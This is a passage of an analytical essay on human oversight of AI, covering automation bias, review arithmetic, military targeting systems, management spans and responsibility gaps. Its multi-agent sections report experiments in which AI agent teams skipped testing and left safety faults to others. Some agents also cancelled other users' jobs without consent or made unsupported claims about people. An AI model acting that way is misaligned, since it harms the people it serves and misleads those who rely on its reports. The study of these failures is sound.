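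The convention's members met again in November. Human Rights Watch counted 70 members, a majority, that had supported negotiating binding rules, but any member can block a decision. On 21 November the members agreed to spend two years developing an "instrument" and left open whether it will be binding, according to Anews' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation* (2026). Activists quoted in Mint's *Nations agree to extend talks on AI killer robots* called the mandate watered down. Governments also disagree about what the September wording means. Turkey said the wording creates no new legal standard and does not require constant direct human control, and Russia said each state should choose its own methods of control.

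### When the system is wrong

Experiments can show whether reviewers weigh the evidence or follow the machine. Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output even when other available evidence shows it is wrong. In *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023), Dratsch and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to assign mammograms to the standard categories of suspicion, with suggestions from what they believed was an AI system. The first ten suggestions were correct, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

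When the AI's suggestion was correct, the least experienced radiologists chose the right category about 80% of the time and the most experienced 82%. When it was wrong, the figures fell to 20% and 46%. Experience helped a good deal, but even the most experienced missed more than half of the errors and departed from nearly a fifth of the correct suggestions. At these rates, the most experienced would get about 28 or 29 of the 40 mammograms right and the least experienced about 25, compared with 28 for someone who copied every suggestion.

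The test was harsh because the radiologists came to trust the fake system, which then gave wrong suggestions 30% of the time. Neighbouring categories can also be hard to tell apart, so choosing the wrong one was not always a serious mistake. The study is good evidence that a wrong suggestion can mislead an expert, but weaker evidence of how often this happens in a clinic.

In *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, Horowitz and Kahn (2024) asked roughly 9,000 adults in nine countries to identify aircraft as friendly or hostile, and let them change their answers after receiving advice. People with the least experience of AI were slightly averse to its advice. Those with a little knowledge were most likely to rely on it too much, and this tendency levelled off among those who knew most. A short introductory course could therefore make some operators more trusting without making them better judges.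 But the participants were members of the public with no lives at stake, so soldiers might behave differently.

Doctors trained to use AI can still be misled by its errors. In *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* (2025), Qazi and colleagues gave 44 doctors in Pakistan six written cases with advice from a language model. All of the doctors had completed a course on using AI. For half of them, the researchers planted errors in the advice on three cases. These doctors scored 73% on average, compared with 85% for the others.

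Checking helps more when the first reader decides without knowing the other's opinion. *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening* (Eisemann et al., 2025) covers more than 460,000 women in German breast screening. If a radiologist called an image normal but the software classified it as highly suspicious, an alert asked the radiologist to look again. These alerts led to 204 diagnoses of cancer in images that a radiologist had first judged normal. Radiologists chose when to use the software, so the study cannot establish its overall benefit as firmly as a randomised trial could. In this study the AI reviewed a person's decision, but people can also usefully review an AI's, as physicians in Medicare's WISeR programme seem to do in Texas.

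### Skill after the AI is gone

A reviewer may lose the ability to spot errors. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń et al., 2025) looked for this at four Polish centres that had introduced software to point out possible growths in the bowel, but where doctors still did some colonoscopies without it. The study compared 795 unaided colonoscopies from the three months before the software arrived with 648 from the three months after. The share in which doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can turn into cancer, fell from 28.4% to 22.4%, or 60 fewer patients per 1,000 (95% confidence interval about 16 to 105).

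The 19 doctors had each done more than 2,000 colonoscopies, so inexperience does not explain the fall. The centres did many more colonoscopies in the second period, which could have contributed to the fall by tiring the doctors or changing the mix of patients. Colonoscopies done with the software in that period also found adenomas in fewer patients than before, only about 25%. Loss of skill is a less natural explanation for that figure, since the software was there to help.

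The study is therefore a reason to measure doctors' skill, but it doesn't prove that AI destroys it. A hospital could schedule some examinations without AI each month and track the detection rate. This would also help it judge whether its doctors could take over if the software failed.

### The arithmetic of review

Suppose an AI system answers 1,000 yes-or-no questions and gets 50 wrong. A reviewer who catches 60% of the errors corrects 30 answers. If she also wrongly reverses 2% of the 950 correct answers, she introduces 19 new errors, so her review reduces the total by 11. A reviewer who catches only 30% of the errors and wrongly reverses just as many correct answers leaves the organisation with 4 more errors than if nobody had checked.

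In general, let *p* be the share of cases the AI gets wrong, *c* the share of its errors the reviewer catches and *w* the share of correct answers she wrongly reverses. Review increases the number of correct answers if

*cp* > *w*(1 − *p*)

If *p* is 5% and *w* is 2%, the reviewer has to catch more than 38% of the errors. The table also shows the results for a better AI system and for a reviewer who sees only the doubtful cases.

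| Review of 1,000 cases | Errors corrected | Correct answers spoiled | Net gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI errs in 50, reviewer catches 60% | 30 | 19 | 11 |
| AI errs in 50, reviewer catches 30% | 15 | 19 | −4 |
| AI errs in 10, reviewer catches 60% | 6 | 20 | −14 |
| AI errs in 50, reviewer catches 60% but sees only 200 doubtful cases that contain 40 of the errors | 24 | 3 | 21 |

In the third row, the reviewer is as good as in the first, but the AI has improved and makes fewer errors for her to correct. Even if she caught all ten, she would still do more harm than good unless she also reversed fewer correct answers. An organisation should therefore measure after each major update whether review still helps.

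The fourth row is the most encouraging, because the reviewer does nearly twice as much good while reading a fifth of the cases. This result depends on having a way to pick out the doubtful cases, such as a separate model or a simple rule about unusual patients. An AI system's own confidence may be a poor guide to which cases are doubtful.

These sums count every mistake equally. Suppose all 1,000 cases are proposals to strike a target, and the reviewer can only stop a strike. The weaker reviewer prevents 15 wrongful attacks and blocks 19 lawful ones. If most of the lawful strikes can wait until the next day, the review is well worth having even though it lowers the number of correct answers.

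### Seconds for each target

Catching errors takes time. OODA Loop's *AI Warfare Becomes Real for US Military With Project Maven* (2024) summarises a Bloomberg article by Katrina Manson that describes a 2020 exercise. A program picked out a decommissioned tank in satellite images and prompted soldiers to confirm it before the system sent a message to a rocket launcher. Manson reported that one American operator could sign off on as many as 80 targets an hour with Maven, up from 30 without it. That leaves 45 seconds for each target instead of two minutes.

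If an operator used to spend most of the two minutes copying information between programs, 45 seconds could leave as much time for judgment as before. The army could test this by planting some false targets and comparing the share that operators catch with and without Maven. Suppose the extra 75 seconds raised the catch rate from 30% to 60% in the earlier example. Reviewing 1,000 cases would take about 33 hours instead of 12.5, and each of the 15 additional corrections would require about 83 minutes of extra work. That might be too much for checking expense claims, but it is very little time to spend preventing an attack on the wrong building.

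The army has aimed for much higher speeds. *Building the Tech Coalition* (Probasco, 2024) describes how the 18th Airborne Corps developed its use of Maven. According to Army Times' *This system may allow small Army teams to probe 1,000 targets*, the goal was to help a commander process 1,000 tactical decisions an hour, and 20 soldiers matched the workload of a targeting cell that had used more than 2,000 people in the 2003 invasion of Iraq. A commander who looked at all 1,000 decisions would have 3.6 seconds for each, or 72 seconds if the 20 soldiers divided them equally. Many of these decisions will be routine, but the commander cannot examine them all.

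Manson told GZERO Media (2026) that adding language models raised the number of targets Maven could process from about 1,000 a day to 5,000. She argues that this speed is eroding people's ability to verify what they approve. Reviewing 5,000 targets in one working day would take eight people at 45 seconds per target, or 21 people at two minutes per target.

### The dispute over Lavender

The best-known claim about rapid approvals concerns Lavender, an AI system that the Israeli army has used in Gaza. In April 2024, the Israeli publications +972 and Local Call reported that Lavender marked people as suspected militants for assassination. Their article relied on six Israeli intelligence officers who had used AI to generate targets. GZERO Media puts the reported number of potential targets at 37,000 and the error rate at 10%.

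One officer said that people often served only as a "rubber stamp" and normally spent about 20 seconds on each target, making sure that the person was male, according to an extract in Longreads (2024). If this is accurate, the check could catch a woman whom Lavender had marked by mistake, but not a man. An error rate of 10% across the whole list would mean about 3,700 people wrongly marked, and most of the men among them would have passed. The approval would fail the tracking test, because a man would have been approved whether or not he was a fighter.

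The army rejects this account. The Conversation reports that, according to the army, analysts must independently examine each target and verify that it meets the definitions in international law. The army also told CNN that it does not use AI to identify terrorists. *Expedient or Reckless?* (Opinio Juris, 2024) reports that the army rejects "outright" the claim that its AI tools form part of a policy to kill tens of thousands of people.

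RUSI's *The Israel Defense Forces' Use of AI in Gaza* points out that outsiders cannot fully check the reports without access to the army's systems. The officers and the army may also be describing different things, since an army can require an independent examination that its analysts skip when they are busy. Even then, the statement to CNN would conflict with the reports. Records of how long each file was open, what the analyst consulted and how many targets analysts rejected would settle much of the dispute.

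### What a reviewer needs

Time is the first requirement, and an organisation can calculate how much it gives the people who check decisions. A receptionist who has to check 400 refusals in an eight-hour day, with no other duties, has 72 seconds for each. She would need longer than that to read a letter from a patient's family and phone the ward.

A reviewer also needs evidence that does not come from the system. Someone who sees only the agent's summary can check whether a refusal follows from it, but not whether the summary left out a relevant fact, such as the presence of blood. Recording a first opinion before seeing the AI's also helps, but it takes time and is probably best kept for serious or doubtful cases.

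The third requirement is skill, both in the work itself and in using the particular system. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, recommends that operators involved in lethal decisions pass examinations to qualify. Given the results in Pakistan, an examination should include cases in which the system is wrong. Organisations could keep planting such cases in reviewers' work afterwards, and give reviewers who miss too many more practice or a lighter workload.

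Finally, the reviewer must be free to disagree without penalty. Penalties include extra work as well as dismissal. If she has to write a page for every override and nothing for an approval, she will catch fewer errors. Time pressure can also act as a penalty, if checking one case makes her late with the next ten. If she will be blamed for a missed cancer but never for a false alarm, she may accept too many of the software's warnings, as some English radiographers did. Supervisors should ask her to explain a sample of her approvals as well as her overrides, and should not punish a reasonable judgment that turns out badly.

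### When approval makes decisions worse

Critics object that requiring human approval can be worse than letting the AI system decide. The arithmetic above shows how this can happen, and there is a good deal of evidence that it does. *When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) combined the results of 106 experiments. On average, people working with AI did worse than the better of the two alone. Working together tended to improve the results when people were better at the task than the AI, and to worsen them when the AI was better.

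Green (2022) makes a different objection in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms*. People often cannot provide the oversight that governments ask of them, so the requirement can make a faulty system look acceptable. A hospital might buy a booking agent that wrongly refuses one patient in 20 only because it can say that receptionists check every refusal. Wiles and colleagues' experiment with "AI employees" suggests that something similar may happen inside firms.

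Both objections are strong against a rule that someone must approve everything, but weaker against human control in general, because people can control a system without approving each action. Aghion and Tirole's model also suggests that a principal with a good adviser does well to investigate fewer cases herself. She can set the objective, test the system on cases where the answer is known, limit it to the kinds of case it handles well and watch for changes. On Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven's account, this can be enough for meaningful control if she understands the system and accepts that she is responsible for what it does.

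The average results in the experiments also hide the cases that matter most. An AI system may beat doctors overall but do badly with a rare disease. A doctor who knows this could examine those patients herself and approve the system's other decisions without review. Some decisions deserve a human check even if it makes the average result slightly worse, because an error, unlike a delay, would be irreversible.

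The hospital's rule for its booking agent fails on this reasoning. If receptionists can spare only ten seconds for each refusal, they could instead spend more than three minutes examining one refusal in 20. The hospital could choose most of the refusals to examine because the request was unusual, and pick the rest at random to catch faults that nobody expected. It should then name the manager, not reception, as the person who decides the other 19.

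## Coordination: layers, staff numbers and teams of agents

A hospital that asks its receptionists to examine one refusal in 20 is rationing their attention. Organisations with several layers ration their managers' attention in a similar way, by having staff settle ordinary cases and pass the rest up. AI can change how many cases reach managers and how long each one takes, which affects how many managers an organisation needs and at which level people make decisions. AI agents that work in teams also have to coordinate, and they often do it badly.

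### Why organisations have layers

*Hierarchies and the organization of knowledge in production* (Garicano, 2000) explains layers in organizations by the cost of acquiring knowledge. Teaching every employee to solve every problem would be wasteful, since most would seldom meet the rare ones. It is cheaper for workers to learn the common problems and ask a specialist about the rest, an arrangement known as management by exception. If workers learned only the rare problems instead, they would need help all day.

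The model gives a formula for a manager's span of control, the number of workers she can look after. Suppose each worker meets one problem an hour. Let *F* be the share of problems that workers solve themselves, and *h* the time in hours that the manager spends on each question they pass up. Each worker then takes up *h*(1 − *F*) of every hour she has, so her span is

1 / (*h*(1 − *F*))

If workers solve 60% of their problems and each question takes her 15 minutes, ten workers send her four questions an hour, which is all she can handle. The table shows some ways AI might change this. The figures are invented.

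| Situation | *h* | *F* | Span | Problems passed up, per 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before AI | 0.25 | 0.6 | 10 | 40 |
| AI helps workers solve more themselves | 0.25 | 0.8 | 20 | 20 |
| AI halves the manager's time per question | 0.125 | 0.6 | 20 | 40 |
| The same, but workers also learn less | 0.125 | 0.2 | 10 | 80 |
| AI helps workers with the easier questions only | 0.33 | 0.8 | 15 | 20 |

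In the second row, a chatbot helps workers with half of the questions they used to ask their manager. She answers as many questions as before, but they come from twice as many workers, so people below her decide more. In the third row, AI summarises each question for her. Her span also doubles, but each worker still refers as many decisions to her as before. Either change would reduce the number of managers a firm needs. A firm with 400 workers and a span of 10 at every level needs 40 supervisors, four managers and a head, or 45 people in three layers. With a span of 20, it needs 20 supervisors and a head, or 21 people in two layers.

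The fourth row accounts for the firm's response. Teaching workers to handle another kind of problem is worthwhile only if the training costs less than the manager's time it saves. When her help becomes cheaper, training saves less, so the firm may cut it and let workers ask more. In this example they ask twice as often, which uses up all the time the AI saved. The last row accounts for the remaining questions being the hard ones. If each takes her 20 minutes instead of 15, her span rises to 15 workers instead of 20.

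The model assumes that workers know when they cannot solve a problem. A worker with a chatbot may get a wrong answer, believe it and never ask for help. The firm would then record a higher *F* and might dismiss some managers, even though its staff were solving no more problems than before.

The formula can also help estimate how many AI agents one person can supervise. Suppose an agent processes 100 invoices an hour and passes two of them to a manager, who needs five minutes for each. Each agent takes ten minutes of her hour, so she can supervise six. If she also checks five of the other invoices for three minutes each, each agent takes 25 minutes and she can supervise only two. A firm that gives her six agents has in effect decided that nobody will check the invoices they don't pass on.

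### What earlier technology did to firms

*The Distinct Effects of Information Technology and Communication Technology on Firm Organization* (Bloom, Garicano and colleagues, 2013) tested these ideas on manufacturing firms in the United States and Europe. It distinguishes technology that makes information easier to get from technology that makes communication easier. With better information, nurses can now diagnose many complaints that once needed a doctor. Ambassadors used to decide matters of war and peace because they could not easily consult their governments, but communication technology now lets them do so.

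The firms' answers fit this distinction. Where a firm had enterprise resource planning software, which combines records of orders, stocks, staff and finance, plant managers had more say over investment, hiring, new products and marketing. Where workers had computer-aided design and manufacturing tools, they had more say over their tasks and pace. Both technologies also went with wider spans for plant managers. Intranets, which make communication easier, went with less autonomy for both workers and plant managers and had no clear effect on spans. The model also predicts no clear effect on spans, since easier communication saves the manager time on each question but brings her more questions.

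Firms that already trusted their plant managers might have been keener to buy the planning software. To deal with this, Bloom and colleagues used each firm's distance from Walldorf, the German town where the leading vendor, SAP, is based, because nearer firms were more likely to have the software. For intranets, they used differences in telephone regulation between countries. The results became stronger. But the first method works only if distance from Walldorf affects autonomy through the software alone, and firms close to Germany may also be run more like German firms.

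AI can make it easier both to get information and to communicate. A chatbot that explains a fault code to a machine operator lets the operator fix the fault alone, while one that summarises every site's meetings for head office makes it easier for managers there to step in. Microsoft's Copilot can do both. The older results are therefore a poor basis for predicting whether AI in general will centralise or decentralise firms, but they do show why it matters what a particular tool is used for.

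They also suggest caution with figures on how many managers AI-using firms employ. A firm that goes from 45 managers to 21 may have let its workers make more decisions, or it may have helped its managers work faster without giving workers more discretion. It may also have cut managers to save money, so that questions now wait longer for an answer. The number of workers per manager would look the same in all three cases. To distinguish them, researchers would need to count the questions workers refer to managers and measure how long the replies take.

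### Twenty people instead of two thousand

A cell of about 20 people in the 18th Airborne Corps used Maven to match the 2003 targeting cell, which had more than 2,000 people and which many regard as the most efficient in American military history.

The evidence comes from Probasco, whose team interviewed members of the corps, Pentagon officials and contractors between June 2023 and February 2024 and attended one exercise. The corps developed its use of Maven in a series of exercises called Scarlet Dragon, which progress from simple simulations to live fire at practice targets. Probasco writes that the corps matched the older cell's performance, but gives no figures for speed, accuracy or mistakes. *Beyond Targeting* (Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco, 2026) repeats the claim and dates the achievement to 2022, but it cites the earlier report, so it is not a second measurement.

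The comparison probably overstates how much labor the software saves. The exercises used practice targets, which do not shoot back or move into a hospital. Satellites and networks also improved between 2003 and 2022, so AI does not explain the whole difference. The figure of 20 covers the targeting cell but apparently not the engineers who supported it. At least 21 companies helped to develop the system, and some of their engineers worked beside the soldiers during exercises, so part of the work may have moved from the army's staff to its vendors' staff. Still, much of the old process was collecting data and passing requests along by hand, which software does well. Even if the true comparison were 200 people against 2,000, the saving would be very large.

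People who pass information along sometimes notice that it is wrong. Suppose each person who handles a target's file has a 2% chance of spotting a particular error, independently of the others. The chance that at least one of them spots it is 64% if 50 people handle the file, but only 10% if five do. Nobody designed this checking as a safeguard, so an organisation that replaces the staff with software is likely to overlook it.

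Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco support wider use of such software but describe several ways a smaller staff could go wrong. Officers learn to double-check what they hear, but may stop if they think the system "already cross-checks everything". Some Centcom staff seem to have wrongly assumed this about Maven before the Minab strike. Leaders who see the software work quickly may also underestimate how many people and how much time the remaining judgements need. A smaller staff is also less resilient if the software fails, since 20 people working at the 2003 cell's rate per person could do only 1% of its job.

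Soldiers in the corps still provided a valuable check on the algorithms. They noticed that an algorithm was performing worse as the weather changed, and worked with the developers to improve it. Operators also switched algorithms off when they saw accuracy fall. To do this, they had to know what a correct result looked like, which they may have learned by doing the work without the software.

### Mission command

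Mission command lets subordinates choose their method and change it without asking, as long as they serve the commander's stated purpose and stay within set limits. Suppose a captain is ordered to hold a bridge so that refugees can cross. If the refugees start using a ford downstream, she can move her soldiers there because she knows the purpose of the order. This suits war because the captain can see the river when the general cannot, and the radio may not work. In Garicano's terms, *h* is high, so it is better to have subordinates who can solve most problems themselves.

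This leads to one argument that AI undermines mission command. If a general can see the ford on his screen and reach the captain in seconds, he has less reason to leave the choice to her. In the study by Bloom and colleagues, intranets were associated with a similar loss of autonomy. The software's need for data may also centralize decisions. Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco want the military to bring together information that individual units now hold, including each pilot's qualifications. At present, a headquarters may have to ask a squadron whether two pilots are qualified to use a certain missile. With a central database, it could check for itself and assign them. This would save time, but the squadron would lose a chance to raise other problems, such as that one of the pilots has hardly slept.

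The opposing argument is that AI can do for a captain what better information did for nurses. If her unit has the satellite images and planning tools that only a large headquarters used to have, she can solve problems she would once have referred to her superiors. Commanders may also trust her with more if they know she can see what they see. In the corps, soldiers who used Maven had a good deal of influence over its development, because the developers revised it every 90 days and tested it with them.

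Both arguments are sound, and the outcome probably depends more on data permissions than on the quality of the AI. Maven can show each user different data according to role and clearance, so whoever sets those permissions largely decides whether a captain sees the whole operation or only her next task. Armies could measure the effect by counting how often a higher headquarters overrules or pre-empts a unit in exercises, with and without the software. They should also jam the network in some of those exercises, because a captain who has followed suggestions from headquarters for two years may struggle without them.

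### Teams of agents with a shared goal

Organisations also give tasks to teams of AI agents, which divide the work among themselves. Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning AI Teams*, tested whether such teams behave as safely as a single agent. All the agents ran on Claude models from Anthropic, where two of the researchers work.

In one task, the agents had to write a program that decides which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis. Their goals were to catch at least 95% of cases and to keep the average cost per patient to $1,000 or less. Treatment cost $4,000, discharge cost $500 and a missed case was fatal. The agents could not meet both goals, so they had to choose between saving lives and saving money. Of the 100 patients in the test, 28 had sepsis, so catching 95% of cases meant treating at least 27 patients. Even if the other 73 were discharged, the average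 cost would be $1,445.

In some runs a single agent did the whole job, and in others a manager agent divided it among eight coding agents. With Mythos Preview, the most capable model in the study, the team caught a share of sepsis cases 59 percentage points lower than the single agent did, which means it missed about 16 more patients out of 28. The gap was around 35 points for two other models and 5 points or less for the two least capable. But on a second task, recommending news articles without spreading misinformation, Mythos Preview had the smallest gap, at 3 points, and the other models had gaps of 12 to 17. A firm therefore cannot assume that a more capable model will make a team either safer or less safe.

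Srinivasan and colleagues attribute the gap to *diffusion of responsibility*, a term from research on bystanders who fail to help because others are present. Agents in teams were less likely to test the finished sepsis program. When they found that it missed patients, they were less likely to fix it and more likely to treat the problem as somebody else's. Differences in whether agents tested the program, discovered the problem and fixed it accounted statistically for 84% of the gap on the sepsis task. This figure is suggestive at best, because another Claude model judged the behaviour from transcripts with each run's outcome already available to it. On the news task, the same behaviour clearly explained the gap for only one model.

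The experiments with remedies are better evidence, because the researchers changed the teams deliberately. Having agents review one another's work did not reliably help, even when they were told to look for safety problems. Telling every coding agent that it was personally responsible for safety did not reliably help either, and a group chat helped only some models. The best remedy had two parts: one coding agent served as safety lead, responsible for making the whole program safe and allowed to change any file, and the manager agent wrote a document setting out the safety requirements. This combination brought teams close to the single agent's level or slightly above it in nearly every case. The lead alone worked for most models on the sepsis task. The document alone helped a little, apparently by making agents more cautious, since they did not test the program any more often.

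The researchers use the single agent as their standard, but its choice is not necessarily right. A team that caught fewer cases also spent less, and it had instructions to save money. Few hospitals would accept savings as an excuse when missed cases are fatal, but in other tasks a team that differs from a single agent might be making a reasonable trade-off.

### One agent for everyone or one each

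The agents in those teams all worked for the same client. If each member of a family or each patient of a clinic has a separate agent, the agents also have to reconcile what different people want. *Worse Together* (Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen, 2026) compared a single agent that served all users with teams in which each user had their own agent, using 77 scenarios in four settings where people share something scarce. The table gives results for Claude Opus 5 when the agents in a team could message one another.

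| What the users share | One shared agent | One agent each | What helped the teams |
|---|---|---|---|
| A computing budget | 64% of the best possible value | 30% | A lead agent with instructions to rank jobs by value |
| A software release deadline | 92% of the best possible value | 81% | Knowing the order of priority |
| A clinic's calendar | 84% of urgent cases handled properly | 71% | Firmer booking instructions |
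| A group order or booking | Met one user's special request about twice as often | | Blocking the purchase until the buying agent had read its messages |

In the first setting, the share of Claude Sonnet 5 agents that ever took any action fell from 66% to 10% as teams grew from four to 16. GPT and Qwen agents had the opposite fault. They stopped or shrank other users' jobs without consent about four to seven times per run, while Opus 5 agents never did. Runs with this interference usually scored higher for the group as a whole, but that does not help a researcher whose job another person's agent has cancelled.

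The clinic was fully booked, so an agent had to move a routine appointment and rebook the person who lost it to get an urgent patient seen. Opus 5's agents often booked the urgent patient for a later day instead. Lack of information was seldom the reason. When the facts about a patient arrived over several calls, at least one agent had all of them in 80% of the cases that Opus 5's teams missed. With firmer instructions, the teams' success rate rose to 95%, above the shared agent's 84%. However, Paliskara and colleagues gave these instructions only to the teams, so a shared agent with the same instructions might have done as well or better.

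The group orders failed because users' special requests often reached the agent placing the order too late for it to take them into account, although almost all of them did arrive. When the researchers reran failed orders with Opus 5 and blocked the purchase until the agent had read its messages, 73% succeeded, compared with 46% when they reran them without that change. Allowing only a lead agent to buy made almost no difference. Naming a lead therefore helps when nobody is setting priorities, but not when the lead acts before reading its messages.

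These results favour a shared agent if the goal is the greatest total benefit to the group. A family might still prefer separate agents, because a shared agent needs personal information about everyone, and whoever holds its account can decide whose wishes come first. A wife whose husband controls the heating from his phone has reason to want her own agent, even if the household's bookings go wrong more often.

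### Chains of delegation

Agents can also delegate tasks to other agents. Suppose a woman asks her AI assistant to get her father to his scan. The assistant passes the job to a travel agency's AI, which passes the driving to a taxi firm's AI. If nobody collects him, the agent that failed may be one she has never heard of.

Tomašev and colleagues propose rules for such chains. Each agent checks the one it hired and sends a signed report to the one that hired it. The assistant would therefore check how well the travel agent's AI supervises the taxi firm's AI, without inspecting the taxi firm itself. Each agent passes on only the permissions that the next one needs. The assistant may have access to the father's medical records, but the taxi firm needs only his address and the time. If an agent behaves suspiciously, the system should cancel its permissions and all those passed down the chain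 from it.

The most distinctive proposal is the "liability firebreak", a point fixed in advance at which an agent must either accept full liability for everything that happens further down the chain or stop and ask the person at the top for new authority. The assistant would either guarantee the whole journey or ask the woman before it handed the job on. A company would have to back the guarantee, since software has no money of its own. With too many firebreaks, she would get so many requests that she would approve them without reading them, a danger that Tomašev and colleagues recognise.

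The proposed design has not been shown to work. Its weakest part is probably the signed report, because a signature proves which agent made a statement but not that the statement is true. In the group orders that Paliskara and colleagues studied, agents running on Claude Opus 5 made at least one unsupported claim about a person in 58% of team runs, as judged by Opus 5 itself. Signed reports would still make it easier to find out which agent had been wrong, but only after the father had missed his scan.

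Under another rule, agents must keep dividing a task until somebody can verify each part. This makes sense for a taxi ride, but it could repeat the failure in the sepsis task, where agents kept to their own parts and neglected the program as a whole. Tomašev and colleagues partly address this by making an agent responsible for the entire task it accepted, so that it cannot blame its subcontractors. The manager agent would then have to make sure that the finished program worked. Srinivasan and colleagues tried something similar by having coding agents report safety concerns to the manager, which had to decide what to do. This did not reliably help, possibly because the manager could read the program's files but not edit them, whereas the safety lead could fix a fault itself.

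## Whether AI leaves no one responsible

Signed reports might show which AI agent failed to order the father's taxi, but they would not settle who is responsible for his missed scan. The agent cannot be sorry, and each company in the chain may truthfully say that it had no reason to expect the mistake. A responsibility gap occurs when someone ought to be responsible for a harm but no one meets the conditions for responsibility. Whether AI creates such gaps depends on who deserves to be held responsible, and people may blame someone even when no one does. They may blame the nearest employee, for example, and Madeleine Elish calls that employee a "moral crumple zone" if he had little control over the system.

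### The argument for a gap

In *The responsibility gap*, Matthias (2004) argues that the usual division of responsibility between user and manufacturer breaks down when a machine keeps learning after it leaves the factory. Someone who burns down his house with a normal candle is responsible for the fire, but the manufacturer is responsible if the candle explodes. Manufacturers normally give users control of a machine by describing in a manual what it will do. Matthias imagines a Mars vehicle that learns from its own camera which ground is easy to cross, and then drives into a hole. The operator on Earth did not command this, and the programmer can say that the method was sound and that the vehicle relied on experience it gained on Mars.

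In *Killer Robots*, Sparrow (2007) imagines an autonomous aircraft that deliberately bombs soldiers who are trying to surrender, perhaps because guarding them would be too great a burden. He argues that it would be unfair to hold the programmers or the commander responsible, and pointless to hold the aircraft responsible. He thinks requiring a person's approval would not fully solve the problem, since a fighter pilot who fires at an aircraft because an AI system has marked it as hostile is relying on a decision the pilot did not make.

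Together, the two papers support this argument:

1. A person is responsible for a harm only if they had enough control over it and could have foreseen it.
2. With some AI systems, no person has enough control and foresight of some of the harms that result.
3. The system itself cannot be responsible.
4. For some of these harms, someone ought to be responsible.

Some harms leave a responsibility gap. Matthias thinks society cannot do without learning machines and must therefore deal with the gap. Sparrow concludes that it would be wrong to send autonomous weapons to war.

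An invented case can test the premises. A hospital uses an AI system to decide who gets its intensive-care beds. The vendor described the system's limits honestly, and the board, the medical director and the regulator all approved it after a long trial. In the trial, the system wrongly refused a bed to 1 patient in 2,000, compared with 1 in 1,000 for doctors. One night it refuses the last bed to a man with pneumonia, keeping it free for an emergency that never comes. He dies on an ordinary ward, though intensive care would have saved him. The system had blood results that nobody on the ward had seen yet. A doctor who had seen them and refused him the bed would have been negligent.

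Unlike the Mars vehicle, many AI systems stop learning before anyone uses them, so a hospital can test the exact version it will install. But tests cover only a sample of patients, and none of them had this man's combination of results.

### Choosing to take the risk

Using a system that nobody can predict may itself be wrong, in which case whoever chose to use it is responsible. Matthias accepts that a manufacturer might be responsible if it sold lifts that learn and didn't properly warn buyers of the dangers. But he thinks there may be no safer alternative, and that a system that learns by trial and error has to make some mistakes. The hospital's board has a similar defence, because doctors made twice as many mistakes as the system. If the board had skipped the trial, it would be to blame and there would be no gap in responsibility.

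Sparrow considers whether autonomous weapons are comparable to artillery. An officer who orders his guns to fire knows that some shells may land off target, and he is responsible for the people they kill. Sparrow allows that the comparison may work for a weapon that is merely unpredictable, but he thinks it fails for one that really chooses its own targets, because the officer did not control that choice.

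Himmelreich (2019), in *Responsibility for Killer Robots*, replies that a commander who sends out an autonomous weapon controls whether anyone faces the risk of being bombed by it. On his definition, a person controls an outcome if it would happen in all relevantly similar situations in which she gives an order, and in none in which she does not. The commander does not control whether the weapon bombs a particular convoy, because in a similar situation it might have bombed another. Himmelreich compares this with a killer who starts a machine that will kill one of two victims at random. The killer is plainly responsible, even though he does not control which of them dies.

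The hospital's board took a risk of this kind. If the system decides on 10,000 patients a year, the board should expect about five wrongful refusals, and it can be 99% sure there will be at least one. Matthias dismisses such statistics because they do not rule out any particular error. However, the board can know that it is putting patients at risk without knowing which of them will suffer.

Himmelreich argues that people can be answerable for taking a risk without being to blame for the outcome. In his example, the commander of a mountain rescue orders a dangerous attempt to save an injured climber who will die without help. The climber and one of the rescuers die. The commander has to answer for her decision and perhaps apologise, but she is blameworthy only if she was reckless or negligent. The hospital's board likewise owes the man's family an explanation, and it has a good one because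 it would have expected ten wrongful refusals a year from doctors.

This seems to me the wrong place to look for a culprit, but the right place to look for someone who must answer.

Himmelreich does not settle how unlikely a harm must be before the person who took the risk is no longer responsible for it, and the reply weakens as the harm becomes less likely.

### Answering for subordinates

Organisations already hold people responsible for the actions of others they do not fully control. United States Army rules, which Himmelreich quotes, make commanders responsible for "everything their command does or fails to do", and employers often have to pay for an employee's negligence. Schulzke, in *Autonomous weapons and distributed responsibility*, argues that the military chain of command can also be used to assign responsibility for what autonomous weapons do.

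The comparison is imperfect, because a soldier who commits a crime is also responsible for it, so his commander need not bear all the blame. Sparrow prefers a comparison with child soldiers, who make choices their commanders do not control but are too young to be responsible for those choices. He expects the same to be true of autonomous weapons. It is not clear that this example helps him, because most people would blame a commander who gives rifles to ten-year-olds for every civilian they shoot. But arming children is wrong in itself, so that judgment may not carry over to someone who uses a well-tested system to allocate beds.

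Someone could also volunteer to take responsibility. In *Bridging the responsibility gap in automated warfare*, Champagne and Tonkens propose "blank check" responsibility, in which a person of high enough standing accepts responsibility in advance for what autonomous machines do. *Can we Bridge AI's responsibility gap at Will?* replies that such a promise can at most make the person answerable, not liable to blame or punishment. That seems right. If the medical director had promised to answer for the bed system, she would have to answer to the man's family, but she would be no guiltier of his death.

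### Whether the system could be responsible

Sparrow's case against holding machines responsible depends on what counts as punishment. He thinks a court that docked an intelligent weapon's wages, confined it or destroyed it would be punishing it only if it suffered, and suffered in a way that would oblige people to make amends if it turned out to be innocent. A machine like that would have moral claims of its own, and armies would have to worry about its death as they do about a soldier's, which would defeat the purpose of building it.

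This argument assumes that only something that can be punished can be responsible. Someone who thinks responsibility is mainly about giving reasons might use a lower standard, which some AI systems might meet because they can produce an explanation on request. The hospital can also retrain its bed system or switch it off, which would protect later patients. But the system would still not understand what the family had lost. The claim that the system cannot be responsible is probably the safest of the four premises for now.

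### Whether anyone ought to be responsible

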